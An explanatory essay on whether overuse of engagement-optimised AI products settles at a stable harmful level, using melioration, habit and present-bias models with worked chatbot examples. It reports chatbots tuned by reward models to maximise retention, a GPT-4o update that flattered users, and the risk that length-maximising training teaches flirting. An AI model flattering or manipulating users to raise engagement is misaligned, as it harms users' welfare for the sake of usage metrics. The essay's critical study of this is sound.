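# Engagement-optimised AI products and whether overuse settles at a stable harmful level

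## What it means for overuse to settle at a harmful level

Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a product to raise measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Social media companies do this with recommender systems, the software that picks the posts and videos in a feed. Chatbot makers can do it by training the model on signs that users want to keep talking. People use these products through thousands of small choices (one more video, one more message), and each may look reasonable at the time even if the total does not. One way this can happen is melioration, psychologists' term for shifting time towards whatever is more rewarding right now while ignoring how the shift changes later rewards.

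Use of an engagement-optimised AI product may fade, grow, swing between binges and abstinence, correct itself, or settle at a level that harms the user. The last outcome is hard to establish because it requires supporting claims about how use changes over time, what the user would choose, and what is good for them.

### How companies tune for engagement

People who run large feeds distinguish engagement from retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action on a single item, such as clicking, liking or spending time watching it. Retention is the active choice to use the platform at all, which companies measure by counting sessions or daily and monthly active users. Engagement optimisation includes optimising for either.

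X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its feed software. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), it then predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. The score is $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like would get 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 from those two terms. The company left the weights out of its 2025 release, then published new ones in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0. The score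 counts only what the user is likely to do, not whether they will be glad of it afterwards.

Ranking of this kind does raise use. Cunningham and colleagues report that in experiments in 2020, people moved to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. However, companies typically decide whether to launch a change from tests of one or two weeks, and longer-term effects can differ. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that relies on short tests can therefore adopt changes that eventually reduce use.

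The target also varies. Instagram's top data scientist told a jury that the company aims to increase the number of sessions by teenagers rather than the time they spend, but admitted that time had risen too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*.

With a chatbot, the company tunes the replies themselves. Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, described its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It used past chats to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a user would carry on after a given reply and whether they would press the button that asks for a different one. The chatbot then drafted several replies, four by default, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This lengthened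 conversations by up to 70%, and the best version raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by about 30%. Training on avoided retries raised retention more than training on continuation alone (24.7% against 12.1%), even though it lengthened conversations much less (3.6% against 23.6%).

General assistants are a less clear case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the model in small-scale tests had liked it. Ratings don't measure use, but they have the same weakness as measures that do, because both record users' reactions in the moment.

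Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a measure of use, so whether ChatGPT counts as engagement-optimised depends on how much they influence training and launch decisions, which OpenAI did not say.

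### Why use is not a measure of benefit

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps and want a refill, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wants more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, base a model of feeds on this example. Each item appeals to a person's impulsive self with probability $p$, and when it does, the person moves on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the person's deliberate self decides whether to leave. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the session therefore continues for an average of $p/(1-p)$ more items, which is one item if $p$ is 0.5 and nine if $p$ is 0.9.

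A platform that raises $p$ will see longer sessions, and the person gains nothing from the added length. But the deliberate self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Engagement can therefore climb steadily and then drop to zero, when the person judges that visits have stopped being worth it and quits outright. None of this requires a greedy company. The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, and its mistake is to read long sessions as evidence of success. (If $p$ is zero, the reading is correct, and longer sessions do mean happier users.)

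Asking people directly reveals the same gap. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated every tweet without being told which list it came from. The ranking favoured partisan and hostile tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. In the theoretical model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), where creators compete for engagement, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

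Long conversations with chatbots are no better as a sign of value. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines users whose chats had drifted into delusion, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations, because keener users may have been more romantic. Even so, a system trained on such logs to maximise conversation length could learn to flirt.

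### Steady states and stability

A person overuses a product when they use it more than they would choose to in advance, taking the later effects into account. Two hours a day can therefore be overuse for one person and not for another.

A steady state is a level of use that stays the same from one period to the next if nothing outside changes. It is stable if use returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if use moves away. For example, two people might each use a product for 120 minutes a day, week after week. The first person's daily use each week equals 60 minutes plus half of the previous week's. If a broken phone cuts one week to 40 minutes a day, the following weeks are 80, 100, 110 and 115, moving back towards 120. The second person's daily use equals one and a half times the previous week's, minus 60 minutes. This rule also keeps use at 120 if nothing disturbs it, but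 a week at 130 leads to 135, 142.5 and then about 154, while a week at 110 leads to 105, 97.5 and then about 86. The two people's use looks identical until something disturbs it, so constant use on its own is weak evidence of stability.

The word "small" in the definition also matters because one person may have two stable levels of use, one low and one high, with an unstable level in between. Someone at the high level would then return to it after a weekend offline, but might settle at the low level after a long enough break.

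### Three claims that need separate evidence

Overuse settles at a stable harmful level if use returns to that level after a disturbance, the level is higher than the user would choose in advance, and the user would be better off with lower use. A researcher has to show all three, because evidence for one is little evidence for the others. Toothbrushing, for example, readily returns to its usual level after an interruption, but it is neither overuse nor harmful.

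The natural way to test whether use returns to its level is to push it away from that level, stop pushing, and see what happens. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) paid Americans to use less social media. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments, and six weeks after they ended it was 12 minutes a day below that of the comparison group. Most of the gap had closed, but the study ended too early to tell whether the rest would.

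The advance choice is harder to observe. Researchers can ask about it in surveys, and about 40% of those participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. But people can say they want to cut back without acting on it. Better evidence comes from commitment devices, which are limits that people place on their own future behaviour, such as a screen-time cap, especially when people are willing to pay for them.

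Whether lower use would help depends on what replaces it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin raises this as a criticism of much of the research on chatbots. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 (an early language model), talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, while the other two activities did not reduce it. A person who replaces an hour of chatbot use with an hour of video may therefore gain nothing, but spending that hour with friends could help.

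A level of use also counts as harmful when people would be better off using the product less, even if they would be worse off without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but that users get $50 billion or more in value from a single platform.

### Other paths that use can take

The novelty of a product can fade. Someone installs an image generator, makes pictures of the family dog every evening for two weeks, and then forgets the app. Most products probably lose most of their users this way, and engagement tuning does not eliminate this loss. At Chai, the share of users who stayed appeared to decay exponentially over time, and Irvine and colleagues found that their reward model only slowed the decay.

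Use can also escalate. Ten minutes with a companion chatbot at bedtime can become an hour, and then use can spread to lunch breaks. Economists model this with a habit stock, a running total of past use that decays over time and raises the desire for present use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who chat with the fictional characters on Character.AI and found that those who interacted more intensively at the start later used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves. This is consistent with escalation but doesn't prove it. Escalation must eventually stop because a day has only 24 hours, so it may end in a plateau.

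A student might delete a video app before exams, reinstall it in the holidays and delete it again the next term. The student's total use can be nearly constant from year to year even though weekly use never settles at one level. Another user notices that late scrolling is costing sleep and starts charging the phone in the kitchen to avoid temptation, which is the extra pull a product has at the moment of use. If this user's scrolling stays down, the overuse has corrected itself.

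Heavy use that is steady and beneficial is the pattern most easily mistaken for a stable harmful level, because a log of sessions alone would look the same in both cases. For example, a learner might practise Spanish with a chatbot for forty minutes every weekday, an amount they would choose in advance, and speak better Spanish for it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports something like this from a small 14-day trial of an emotional-support chatbot. The number of sessions per day showed no trend, participants typed less over time, and their average rating of the chatbot's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. However, two weeks is short, and ratings of immediate helpfulness don't measure lasting benefit.

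### What a flat average can hide

Suppose four people each use an app for 60 minutes a day. A year later, one uses it for 120 minutes, two still use it for 60, and one has left. The average is still 60, although half the group has changed how much they use the app. If the company counts only active users, the average has risen to 80, and nobody can tell from that figure whether people increased their use or light users left.

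People do not quit at random. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the people who answered the follow-up survey had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. Average use among those who remain therefore rises even if no individual's use changes. Overuse also varies widely between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of their participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The claim that use has settled is about individuals, so testing it requires records that follow the same people, including those who quit.

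### Addiction in economics and in medicine

Economists use the word "addiction" to mean habit formation, in which use today raises use tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, in which people plan to cut down but don't follow through. Habit formation alone need not be harmful, since people can form a habit of exercising. When the two occur together, they compound, because each lapse strengthens the habit. Researchers can measure both in anyone, without deciding whether that person is ill.

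For clinicians, harmful overuse means a disorder in which a person persists in a behaviour despite harmful consequences and has difficulty controlling it. Their main reference in the United States is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), published by the American Psychiatric Association. The association states that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the current edition and that internet gaming appears in an appendix as a condition needing further study. DSM-5 does not recognise social media addiction or chatbot addiction as a diagnosis. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder, while *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2025) lists problematic social media use only as a possible addition.

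Speakers at a 2024 meeting of the American Psychiatric Association defined problematic social media use by the problems it causes, not its frequency, so hours of use would not be enough for a diagnosis. One of them, the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza, noted that there are no agreed criteria for calling it an addiction. Questionnaires for it exist, but researchers disagree about what they measure.

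## How a series of small choices can settle at a poor outcome

Using a chatbot involves many small choices, and a person's welfare depends on the overall proportions that result. Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, and his colleague Drazen Prelec called choices like these distributed choice. In *Melioration* (1991), they point out that people's complaints about their own behaviour, such as overeating, overspending or working too hard, cluster around choices of this kind. Their theory explains how such choices can settle at a proportion that the person would not have picked.

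### The matching law and melioration

The theory grew out of the matching law, which describes how animals divide their time. If a pigeon can peck at two keys that each deliver food now and then, the law states that each key's share of the pecks equals its share of the food. In symbols, $B_1/B_2 = R_1/R_2$, where $B$ is the amount of behaviour and $R$ the amount of reward. Rearranging gives $R_1/B_1 = R_2/B_2$, so a peck yields the same amount of food on average on either key. Herrnstein reports in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) that several hundred experiments, mostly on animals but some on people, have found approximately this pattern.

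Melioration is Herrnstein's explanation of how behaviour reaches the state described by the matching law. The animal or person compares the current average payoffs of the activities and shifts time towards the activity with the higher payoff. That shift may change the payoffs. The process stops when the payoffs are equal or when all the time goes to one activity.

Herrnstein illustrated this with tennis. A player whose opponent has come to the net can lob the ball overhead or hit a passing shot to the side. Both work better as a surprise, but surprise matters more for the lob. In his example, a lob wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent doesn't expect it and 10% when they fully expect it, while a passing shot wins 40% and 30%. Almost everyone he asked said they would use whichever shot was working better and switch when it stopped working. A player who does this ends up lobbing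 about two thirds of the time, and both shots then win about 37% of points. Lobbing only 40% of the time would win about 44%. But to keep to that mix, the player has to hit passing shots 60% of the time even though lobs are winning far more often (58% against 34%).

Melioration can turn out worse than choosing whatever is best at each instant. In an example from Prelec (1982), always choosing the option more likely to produce a reward on the next try yields a reward rate of 3.48, while matching yields 3.00, the lowest of the three rules he compares.

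### Internalities

Equal payoffs can be a poor resting point because each choice may change what later choices are worth. Economists call the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours an externality. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) call the equivalent within one person an internality, meaning a cost or benefit to a person's later self that they leave out of account when choosing. For example, someone with free caviar and free hamburgers might eat caviar whenever it seems slightly more appealing, until it tastes no better to them than hamburger. If they had rationed it, it would have stayed a treat.

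Some internalities are benefits. The first month of learning the guitar is dull, but each hour of practice makes later hours more enjoyable. Herrnstein and Prelec conclude that people spend too little time on activities whose average payoff rises with use, and too much on those with an addiction-like pattern. Melioration does no damage when payoffs don't depend on past choices. A person offered ten dollars or five takes the ten every time, which is also the best choice overall.

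### A chatbot and a circle of friends

Suppose that a person divides their free time between a companion chatbot and friends, and that $x$ is the share that has recently gone to the chatbot. Each hour with the chatbot has a payoff of $9 - 7x$, because its novelty wears off. Each hour with friends has a payoff of $5 - 2x$, because neglected friendships lose value. (The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.) The person's average payoff over all their free time is then

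$$A(x) = x(9-7x) + (1-x)(5-2x) = 5 + 2x - 5x^2.$$

| Share of time with the chatbot | Payoff of chatbot | Payoff of friends | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At first the payoff is 9 from the chatbot and 5 from friends, so the person starts using the chatbot. They keep shifting time towards it until both payoffs are 3.4, when the chatbot's share of their time is $x = 0.8$. Their average payoff would be highest, at 5.2, with a share of 0.2. It would be 5.0 if they never used the chatbot, so they end up worse off than if it did not exist.

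Someone who meliorates will not stay at the best share, because time with the chatbot is worth 3 units more there than time with friends. If they move another hundredth of their time to the chatbot, they notice the gain of about 0.030 on the time they moved, but not the losses of 0.014 in total on the time they were already spending with the chatbot and 0.016 on their time with friends. These losses cancel the gain, which is why 0.2 is the best share.

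Use also returns to 0.8 from either side. At 0.7 the payoff is 4.1 from the chatbot and 3.6 from friends, so use rises; at 0.9 the payoffs are 2.7 and 3.2, so it falls. If the person changes the share each week by a tenth of the difference in payoffs, next week's share is $0.5x + 0.4$, and the distance from 0.8 halves every week. Starting from 0.2, the share goes to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, and starting from 1 it goes to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. A complete break does not help for long, because it makes the chatbot fresh again. From zero, the share climbs to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 over the next four weeks.

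Use may never settle if the person reacts faster. If they change the share by four tenths of the difference instead, a week at 0.6 leads to a week at 1, then back to 0.6, and so on indefinitely. Whether 0.8 is stable therefore depends on how gradually people adjust as well as on the payoffs.

When use settles, the person gets a payoff of 3.4 from a chatbot that once gave them 9. They may truthfully say they no longer enjoy it much, but they carry on because an evening with friends is now no better. Herrnstein and colleagues describe the same trap in people who overwork: as their family life deteriorates, work becomes relatively more attractive, so they work even more, until the payoffs from the two are equal.

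Improving the chatbot makes this user worse off. If each hour with it yields one more unit, the two payoffs become equal only when the user spends all their time on it, and the average payoff falls from 3.4 to 3. An annoyance that takes one unit off each hour with the chatbot cuts use to 0.6 of the user's time and raises the average payoff to 3.8, even after counting the annoyance. Herrnstein makes this argument about taxes on addictive goods, which move the resting point towards the best share without reaching it. He adds that rewarding the alternative also works. In the example, one extra unit for each hour with friends also cuts use to 0.6, but raises the average payoff to 4.8.

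### Partial attention to later effects

Few people completely ignore the later effects of their choices, so Herrnstein and colleagues include a weight, $\mu$, for how far a person takes an internality into account. At $\mu = 0$ the person meliorates, and at $\mu = 1$ they choose the best overall mix. Economists who treat addiction as a fully foreseen choice, as Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy did, in effect assume $\mu = 1$.

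In the chatbot example, an increase in use lowers the value of the rest of the person's time at a rate of $2 + 5x$. The person stops increasing their use when the chatbot's advantage equals the part of that cost they take into account:

$$4 - 5x = \mu(2 + 5x).$$

Someone who gives the later effects half their proper weight settles at 0.4. Their average payoff is 5.0, the same as without the chatbot. A moderate mistake can cancel a product's whole benefit, and only a larger mistake makes the product harmful overall.

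Herrnstein and colleagues give two reasons why a person may put little weight on later effects. The person may not know about them or see what follows from them, or may know but find the immediate reward too hard to resist. Both reasons lead to the same level of use, but information may help in the first case, while the second may require a commitment device.

### Complete takeover and tipping points

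Small changes to the payoffs produce different outcomes. Suppose friendships suffer more from neglect, so that an hour with friends is worth $5 - 4x$, while an hour with the chatbot is still worth $9 - 7x$. The chatbot's payoff is now higher at every share $x$, so its share rises to 1, where an hour with the chatbot is worth 2 and an hour with friends is worth 1. The average payoff is $5 - 3x^2$, so the best share is zero and any use does some harm. Yet someone who compares current payoffs would never see a reason to switch back to friends.

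Now suppose that the chatbot is less appealing to begin with and has a payoff of $4 - 2x$, while friends have a payoff of $5 - 4x$. The payoffs are equal at $x = 0.5$, but this resting point is unstable. At 0.4 the payoff from friends is slightly higher (3.4 against 3.2), so the person drifts back to them entirely. At 0.6 the payoff from the chatbot is slightly higher (2.8 against 2.6), so the person drifts towards using only the chatbot. The person's average payoff is 5 with friends alone and 2 with the chatbot alone. Someone whose friends all go away for the summer might cross the threshold and stay with the chatbot after they return. In this case a long break from the chatbot would work, provided it brought the person's recent share of chatbot use below one half.

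*A Characterization of Melioration in Game Theoretic Frameworks* (Apesteguia, 2001) defines stability for any number of activities. With two, a mix of both is stable when extra use of one lowers its own payoff by more than it lowers the other's. In the original example, novelty wears off faster than friendships fade, so use settles at a mix of the two. When friendships fade faster, use moves to an extreme.

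Melioration alone does not predict that overuse will settle at an intermediate level. Whether it does depends on how the payoffs change with use, which the experimenter controls in the laboratory. In many of the experiments behind the matching law, food became more likely on a key the longer the animal went without choosing it. Staddon (2014) notes in *On Choice and the Law of Effect* that such arrangements have stabilising feedback built in. The animals' steady behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people's use will stabilise with a product whose payoffs nobody has measured.

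Other people's choices matter too. Apesteguia extends the theory to people whose payoffs depend on one another and proves that, under certain conditions, there is a joint mix at which all of them are meliorating. Suppose the friends in the original example get their own chatbots and become harder to meet, so that an hour with them is worth $4 - 2x$. The person's chatbot use then rises from 0.8 to 1, even though neither the person nor the chatbot has changed.

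### Heyman's account of addiction

Gene Heyman, a psychologist who worked with Herrnstein, used the theory to explain addiction. *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* (Heyman, 1996) addresses conflicting evidence about whether addiction is a compulsion or a choice. Addicts keep using drugs despite terrible consequences, but they also cut down when prices rise or they are threatened with punishment. Heyman argues that how often people do something depends on its value relative to the alternatives. A drug that lowers its own value can still take up more of a person's life if it also lowers the value of everything else.

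*Addiction* (Heyman, 2013) describes a dinner guest whose host keeps offering brandy. At each offer, the guest would rather have the drink than not, but every drink makes later drinks less enjoyable and damages the rest of the guest's life. A guest who considers one drink at a time accepts every offer, and the binge never ends unless something changes, whereas a guest who compares whole patterns of drinking always declines. The two guests value the next glass equally and differ only in how they frame the choice. Heyman calls these frames local and global, and other writers speak of local and overall bookkeeping.

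Another of Heyman's illustrations, which resembles the chatbot example, has a less extreme gap. A person who decides one choice at a time takes a drug on about 80% of occasions, while a person who compares overall patterns takes it on about 18%. If they have a highly valued alternative that drug use does not spoil, such as an absorbing activity that becomes more rewarding with practice, both use the drug moderately and the gap nearly vanishes. This predicts that two people with the same product and the same self-control can end up with very different habits because only one of them has such an alternative.

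Heyman concludes that addiction can occur without a disease process in the brain. Drugs change the brain, but he argues that addicts can still refuse them, citing surveys in which most addicts eventually quit. He explains relapse as a return from the global frame, in which a person weighs a series of choices together, to the local one, in which they weigh each choice separately.

If people can change frames, however, a harmful resting point lasts only as long as the person keeps using the local frame. The theory then fits both people who stay and people who leave. Predicting which will happen requires knowing what changes the frame, but Heyman deliberately leaves open how people make their choices. He does note that people and animals usually drift to the local resting point, and that they tend to need special help to reach the global one, such as signals that show how one choice affects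 the next.

Heyman also holds that for most goods the two frames lead to similar levels of use. Addictive goods differ because they tend to undermine competing activities, satisfy people slowly, have few substitutes, intoxicate, and bring benefits now and harm later. A companion chatbot is available at once and any harm to friendships comes later, but it does not intoxicate and has plenty of substitutes. Applying Heyman's theory to it therefore requires evidence that heavy use makes the rest of the user's life less rewarding, not just evidence of long hours.

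### Objections and replies

People often notice what their habits are doing to them. Some avoid drugs because they fear addiction, and some eat little during the day to enjoy dinner more. Herrnstein and colleagues mention both cases and concede that melioration is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. They ask instead under what conditions people meliorate.

Rules can overcome the problem. If the person in the chatbot example uses it only on Sundays, the share is about 0.14 and the average payoff is 5.18, almost the best possible. Herrnstein and colleagues argue that such rules exist because people choose badly without them. They suggest that customs such as three meals a day and the nine-to-five working day serve partly to prevent this, as do proverbs about procrastination. The person would also be tempted to break the rule, because every Monday the payoff would be about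 8 from the chatbot and about 4.7 from friends. Even in a simple laboratory task, where the researchers told participants which option slowed their earnings, only three of 12 came close to the best strategy.

Total abstinence is a cruder rule, and in the example it gives 5.0, a little below the best result but far above the resting point. Herrnstein argues that abstinence works because people who never indulge don't experience how rewarding small amounts are. The example also shows how someone can benefit from losing an option, which is hard to explain if people always choose what is best for them.

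A different objection is that melioration may be a sensible response to ignorance. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) studied a game in which one option always had the better chance of paying immediately but reduced the chances for both options over the next ten choices. Most participants favoured it. The researchers then modelled an ideal learner with no such bias, designed to maximise long-run earnings. After 800 choices, the number participants made, this learner could still rate the harmful option as better. A person would need close to 24 hours in the laboratory to gather enough evidence to the contrary. When each choice affected the next five choices instead of the next ten, learning was about a hundred times faster.

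The form payoffs take also affects how well people choose. *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002) reports that people chose well when the options paid different amounts, but meliorated when the options differed in their probability of paying. Practice without rewards helped them overcome this. Friendships are much harder to learn about than either task, because one missed evening makes almost no difference, the effects take months to appear, and the payoff isn't displayed on a screen.

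Herrnstein answers the complaint that such problems are too complicated by arguing that few everyday decisions are simpler. If complexity stops people from choosing well in the laboratory, they will often choose badly outside it too. Sims and colleagues make a good case that melioration does not prove impulsiveness or irrationality, but a user who cannot learn the later effects still ends up at 0.8 with a payoff of 3.4. This is overuse if the user would choose less once they understood those effects. Ignorance cannot explain every case, however, because many smokers know the health risks and continue to smoke, as Sims and colleagues acknowledge.

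The theory is vaguest about time. Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, objects that melioration is poorly defined and refers only to events in the recent past. The length of that period matters because the theory predicts harm only if people compare short enough periods. Suppose someone uses the chatbot a fifth of the time. If they compare single evenings, one with the chatbot scores 7.6 and one without it scores 4.6, so they increase their use. If they compare a year at their current level with a year of using it four-fifths of the time, the scores are 5.2 and 3.4, so they stay where they are.

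Herrnstein and colleagues offer a partial reply. They found that people were more likely to meliorate when the effects of past choices were spread over a longer run of choices. This leads to the testable prediction that people should overuse a product more when its harms build up slowly than when they appear the next morning. But researchers would still need to measure separately how far back or ahead a particular user looks. Otherwise, they can always choose, after the fact, a period that fits whatever the user did.

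## How habit and weak self-control set a steady level of use

Melioration does not specify how far back a person looks. Economists' models of habit do, by setting a rate at which the habit stock, a running total of past use, decays. If half the stock fades each week, an hour of use counts as 30 minutes a week later and 15 minutes the week after. In these models, whether use settles depends on how strongly past use raises present use, and whether the settled level is overuse depends on how well people stick to their plans.

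### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that people foresee all the effects of their use and follow the plan that is best for them over their whole lives. They apply this to heroin and cigarettes, but also to work, music, television and religion. The stock of past use, $S$, grows with current use $c$ and fades at a rate $\delta$, so $dS/dt = c - \delta S$. It stays constant when current use exactly replaces what fades.

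With a harmful habit, a larger stock of past use makes a given amount of use less satisfying (tolerance) but makes an extra unit of use worth more (reinforcement). A heavy user may therefore enjoy an evening of videos less than a newcomer would and still find it harder to skip.

Someone who foresees all this counts the later harm as part of the price of each hour. As the stock grows, both the desire for another hour and its full price can rise, and past use increases present use only if the desire rises faster. Near a steady state, the condition is

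$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS},$$

where $\sigma$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much the stock adds to the value of extra use, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ is how quickly the harm from a growing stock accelerates. Habits therefore take hold more easily in impatient people, and with products whose effects wear off quickly.

A moderate habit of this kind has a stable steady state. After a period of heavier use, a person wants the product more, but the extra use this leads to doesn't fully replace what fades from the stock, so use returns to its usual level. With a strong habit, the extra use more than replaces what fades, so use keeps rising after a small increase.

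### The line between light and heavy users

If a habit reinforces itself strongly at first but more weakly once the stock of past use is large, there can be an unstable level of use with a stable level above it. People who start below the unstable level drift towards not using the product at all, people who start above it climb to the stable level, and hardly anyone remains a light user for long. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples, because most people either abstain or use a lot. They suggest that drinking varies more smoothly because many people don't find alcohol addictive. These patterns only weakly support the theory, since differences in how much people like a product may also produce them.

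If there is a dividing line, a temporary event can have a permanent effect. A teenager who smokes under peer pressure, or a soldier who takes heroin during a war, may build up enough stock to stay above the line after the peer pressure or the war ends. A price cut can have the same effect by lowering the line, so that people who were on their way to quitting start using more instead.

The model also explains why people quit abruptly. When a habit is strong, an hour of use today is worth much more to someone who will use heavily tomorrow than to someone who won't. Heavy use and abstinence can both be sensible plans, but moderate use gives up much of the pleasure while keeping the craving. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only when people go "cold turkey", despite the pain, while weaker habits can taper off. Failed attempts to quit also fit the model, because a smoker who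 doesn't know what will ease withdrawal may try a clinic, chewing gum and jogging before finding something that works.

The model produces binges when it includes two stocks. In Becker and Murphy's example, eating increases both appetite, which encourages more eating and fades quickly, and body weight, which discourages eating and falls slowly. Appetite increases eating until the added weight curbs it. Eating then falls, appetite fades, and the cycle restarts once weight is low enough. A video app could produce a similar cycle if the taste for it faded within days but the work neglected while watching took weeks to clear.

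### Heavy use without overuse

In this model, a person who stays at the stable level is not overusing the product, however high that level is, because a rational addict's later choices always match their earlier plans. Each hour of use may lower their later well-being, but they have taken that into account and judged the hour worth it.

Critics objected that this theory implies addicts are happy, whereas real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because of events such as a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They also compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, the smokers will quit and the single people will marry when they find a way to make the benefits sufficiently outweigh the drawbacks.

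The first reply is sound, since an unhappy person isn't necessarily choosing badly. The second is less convincing because smokers act on their complaints. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) distinguishes aids that make abstaining less unpleasant from devices that make smoking less attractive. A rational addict might want the aids but has no use for the devices, because making an option worse doesn't help someone who can decline it. Yet smokers in one study used such a device, tearing up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

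### Why people use more than they planned

Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's habit stock but add present focus, an extra weight on whatever is immediate. If we leave ordinary discounting aside, their smokers maximise

$$U_t + \beta\,(U_{t+1} + U_{t+2} + \dots),$$

where $U_t$ is satisfaction in period $t$ and $\beta$ is below 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.8, and that an hour of scrolling on Thursday night is worth 10 at the time but costs 12 in tiredness the next day. On Sunday both figures lie in the future and shrink equally, so the person plans not to scroll. On Thursday the 10 is immediate while the 12 shrinks to 9.6, so they scroll.

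Even a slight present bias matters when the later harm is large. Gruber and Köszegi estimate the value of the life lost to smoking at about $30 a pack, so a smoker with a $\beta$ of 0.9 ignores about $3 of harm per pack. They could not tell from cigarette price data whether smokers are present-focused, because smokers with and without this bias cut down when they learn of a coming price rise.

Whether people know about their bias also matters. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. People who foresee such failures can look for commitment devices. But foresight can also lead people to consume more. Gruber and Köszegi suggest that some people binge before starting an important job because they know the job will keep the binge from becoming a habit. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*,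 O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) conclude that in realistic settings self-control problems are a plausible source of severely harmful addictions only if people are partly unaware of those problems.

Allcott and colleagues model temptation instead of present focus, treating it as a fixed addition to the value of each minute. This leads to similar behaviour and makes the arithmetic easier.

People can also misjudge the habit itself. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. A new user of a companion chatbot may expect it to be as easy to skip in three months as it is today, and so ignore the habit that each evening's use builds. A heavy user may make the opposite mistake and expect every future evening without the chatbot to feel as bad as the first.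 Knowing about habits is not enough to prevent this error, since Allcott and colleagues' participants predicted their own habit formation well but barely acted on it.

### A simple model of habit and temptation

Suppose that a person chooses $x$ minutes of use a day to maximise

$$(b + T + Ls)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

where $b$ is the product's basic appeal, $T$ is temptation, $s$ is the habit stock and $L$ is how much each unit of stock adds to use. The last term makes each further minute worth less than the one before. The person's choice is then $x = b + T + Ls$. This is a simplified form of Allcott and colleagues' model, for people who completely ignore how today's use affects tomorrow's habit.

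The stock follows $s(t+1) = r\,(s(t) + x(t))$, where $r$ is the share that survives from one period to the next. Substituting the person's choice gives

$$s(t+1) = r(1+L)\,s(t) + r(b+T).$$

Each period multiplies the distance from the steady state by $r(1+L)$. If this number is below 1, the distance shrinks and use settles. If it is above 1, the distance grows. In a steady state the stock equals $rx/(1-r)$, and putting this into the person's choice gives

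$$x^* = \frac{b+T}{1 - Lr/(1-r)}.$$

The long-run effect of temptation is therefore its immediate effect divided by $1 - Lr/(1-r)$.

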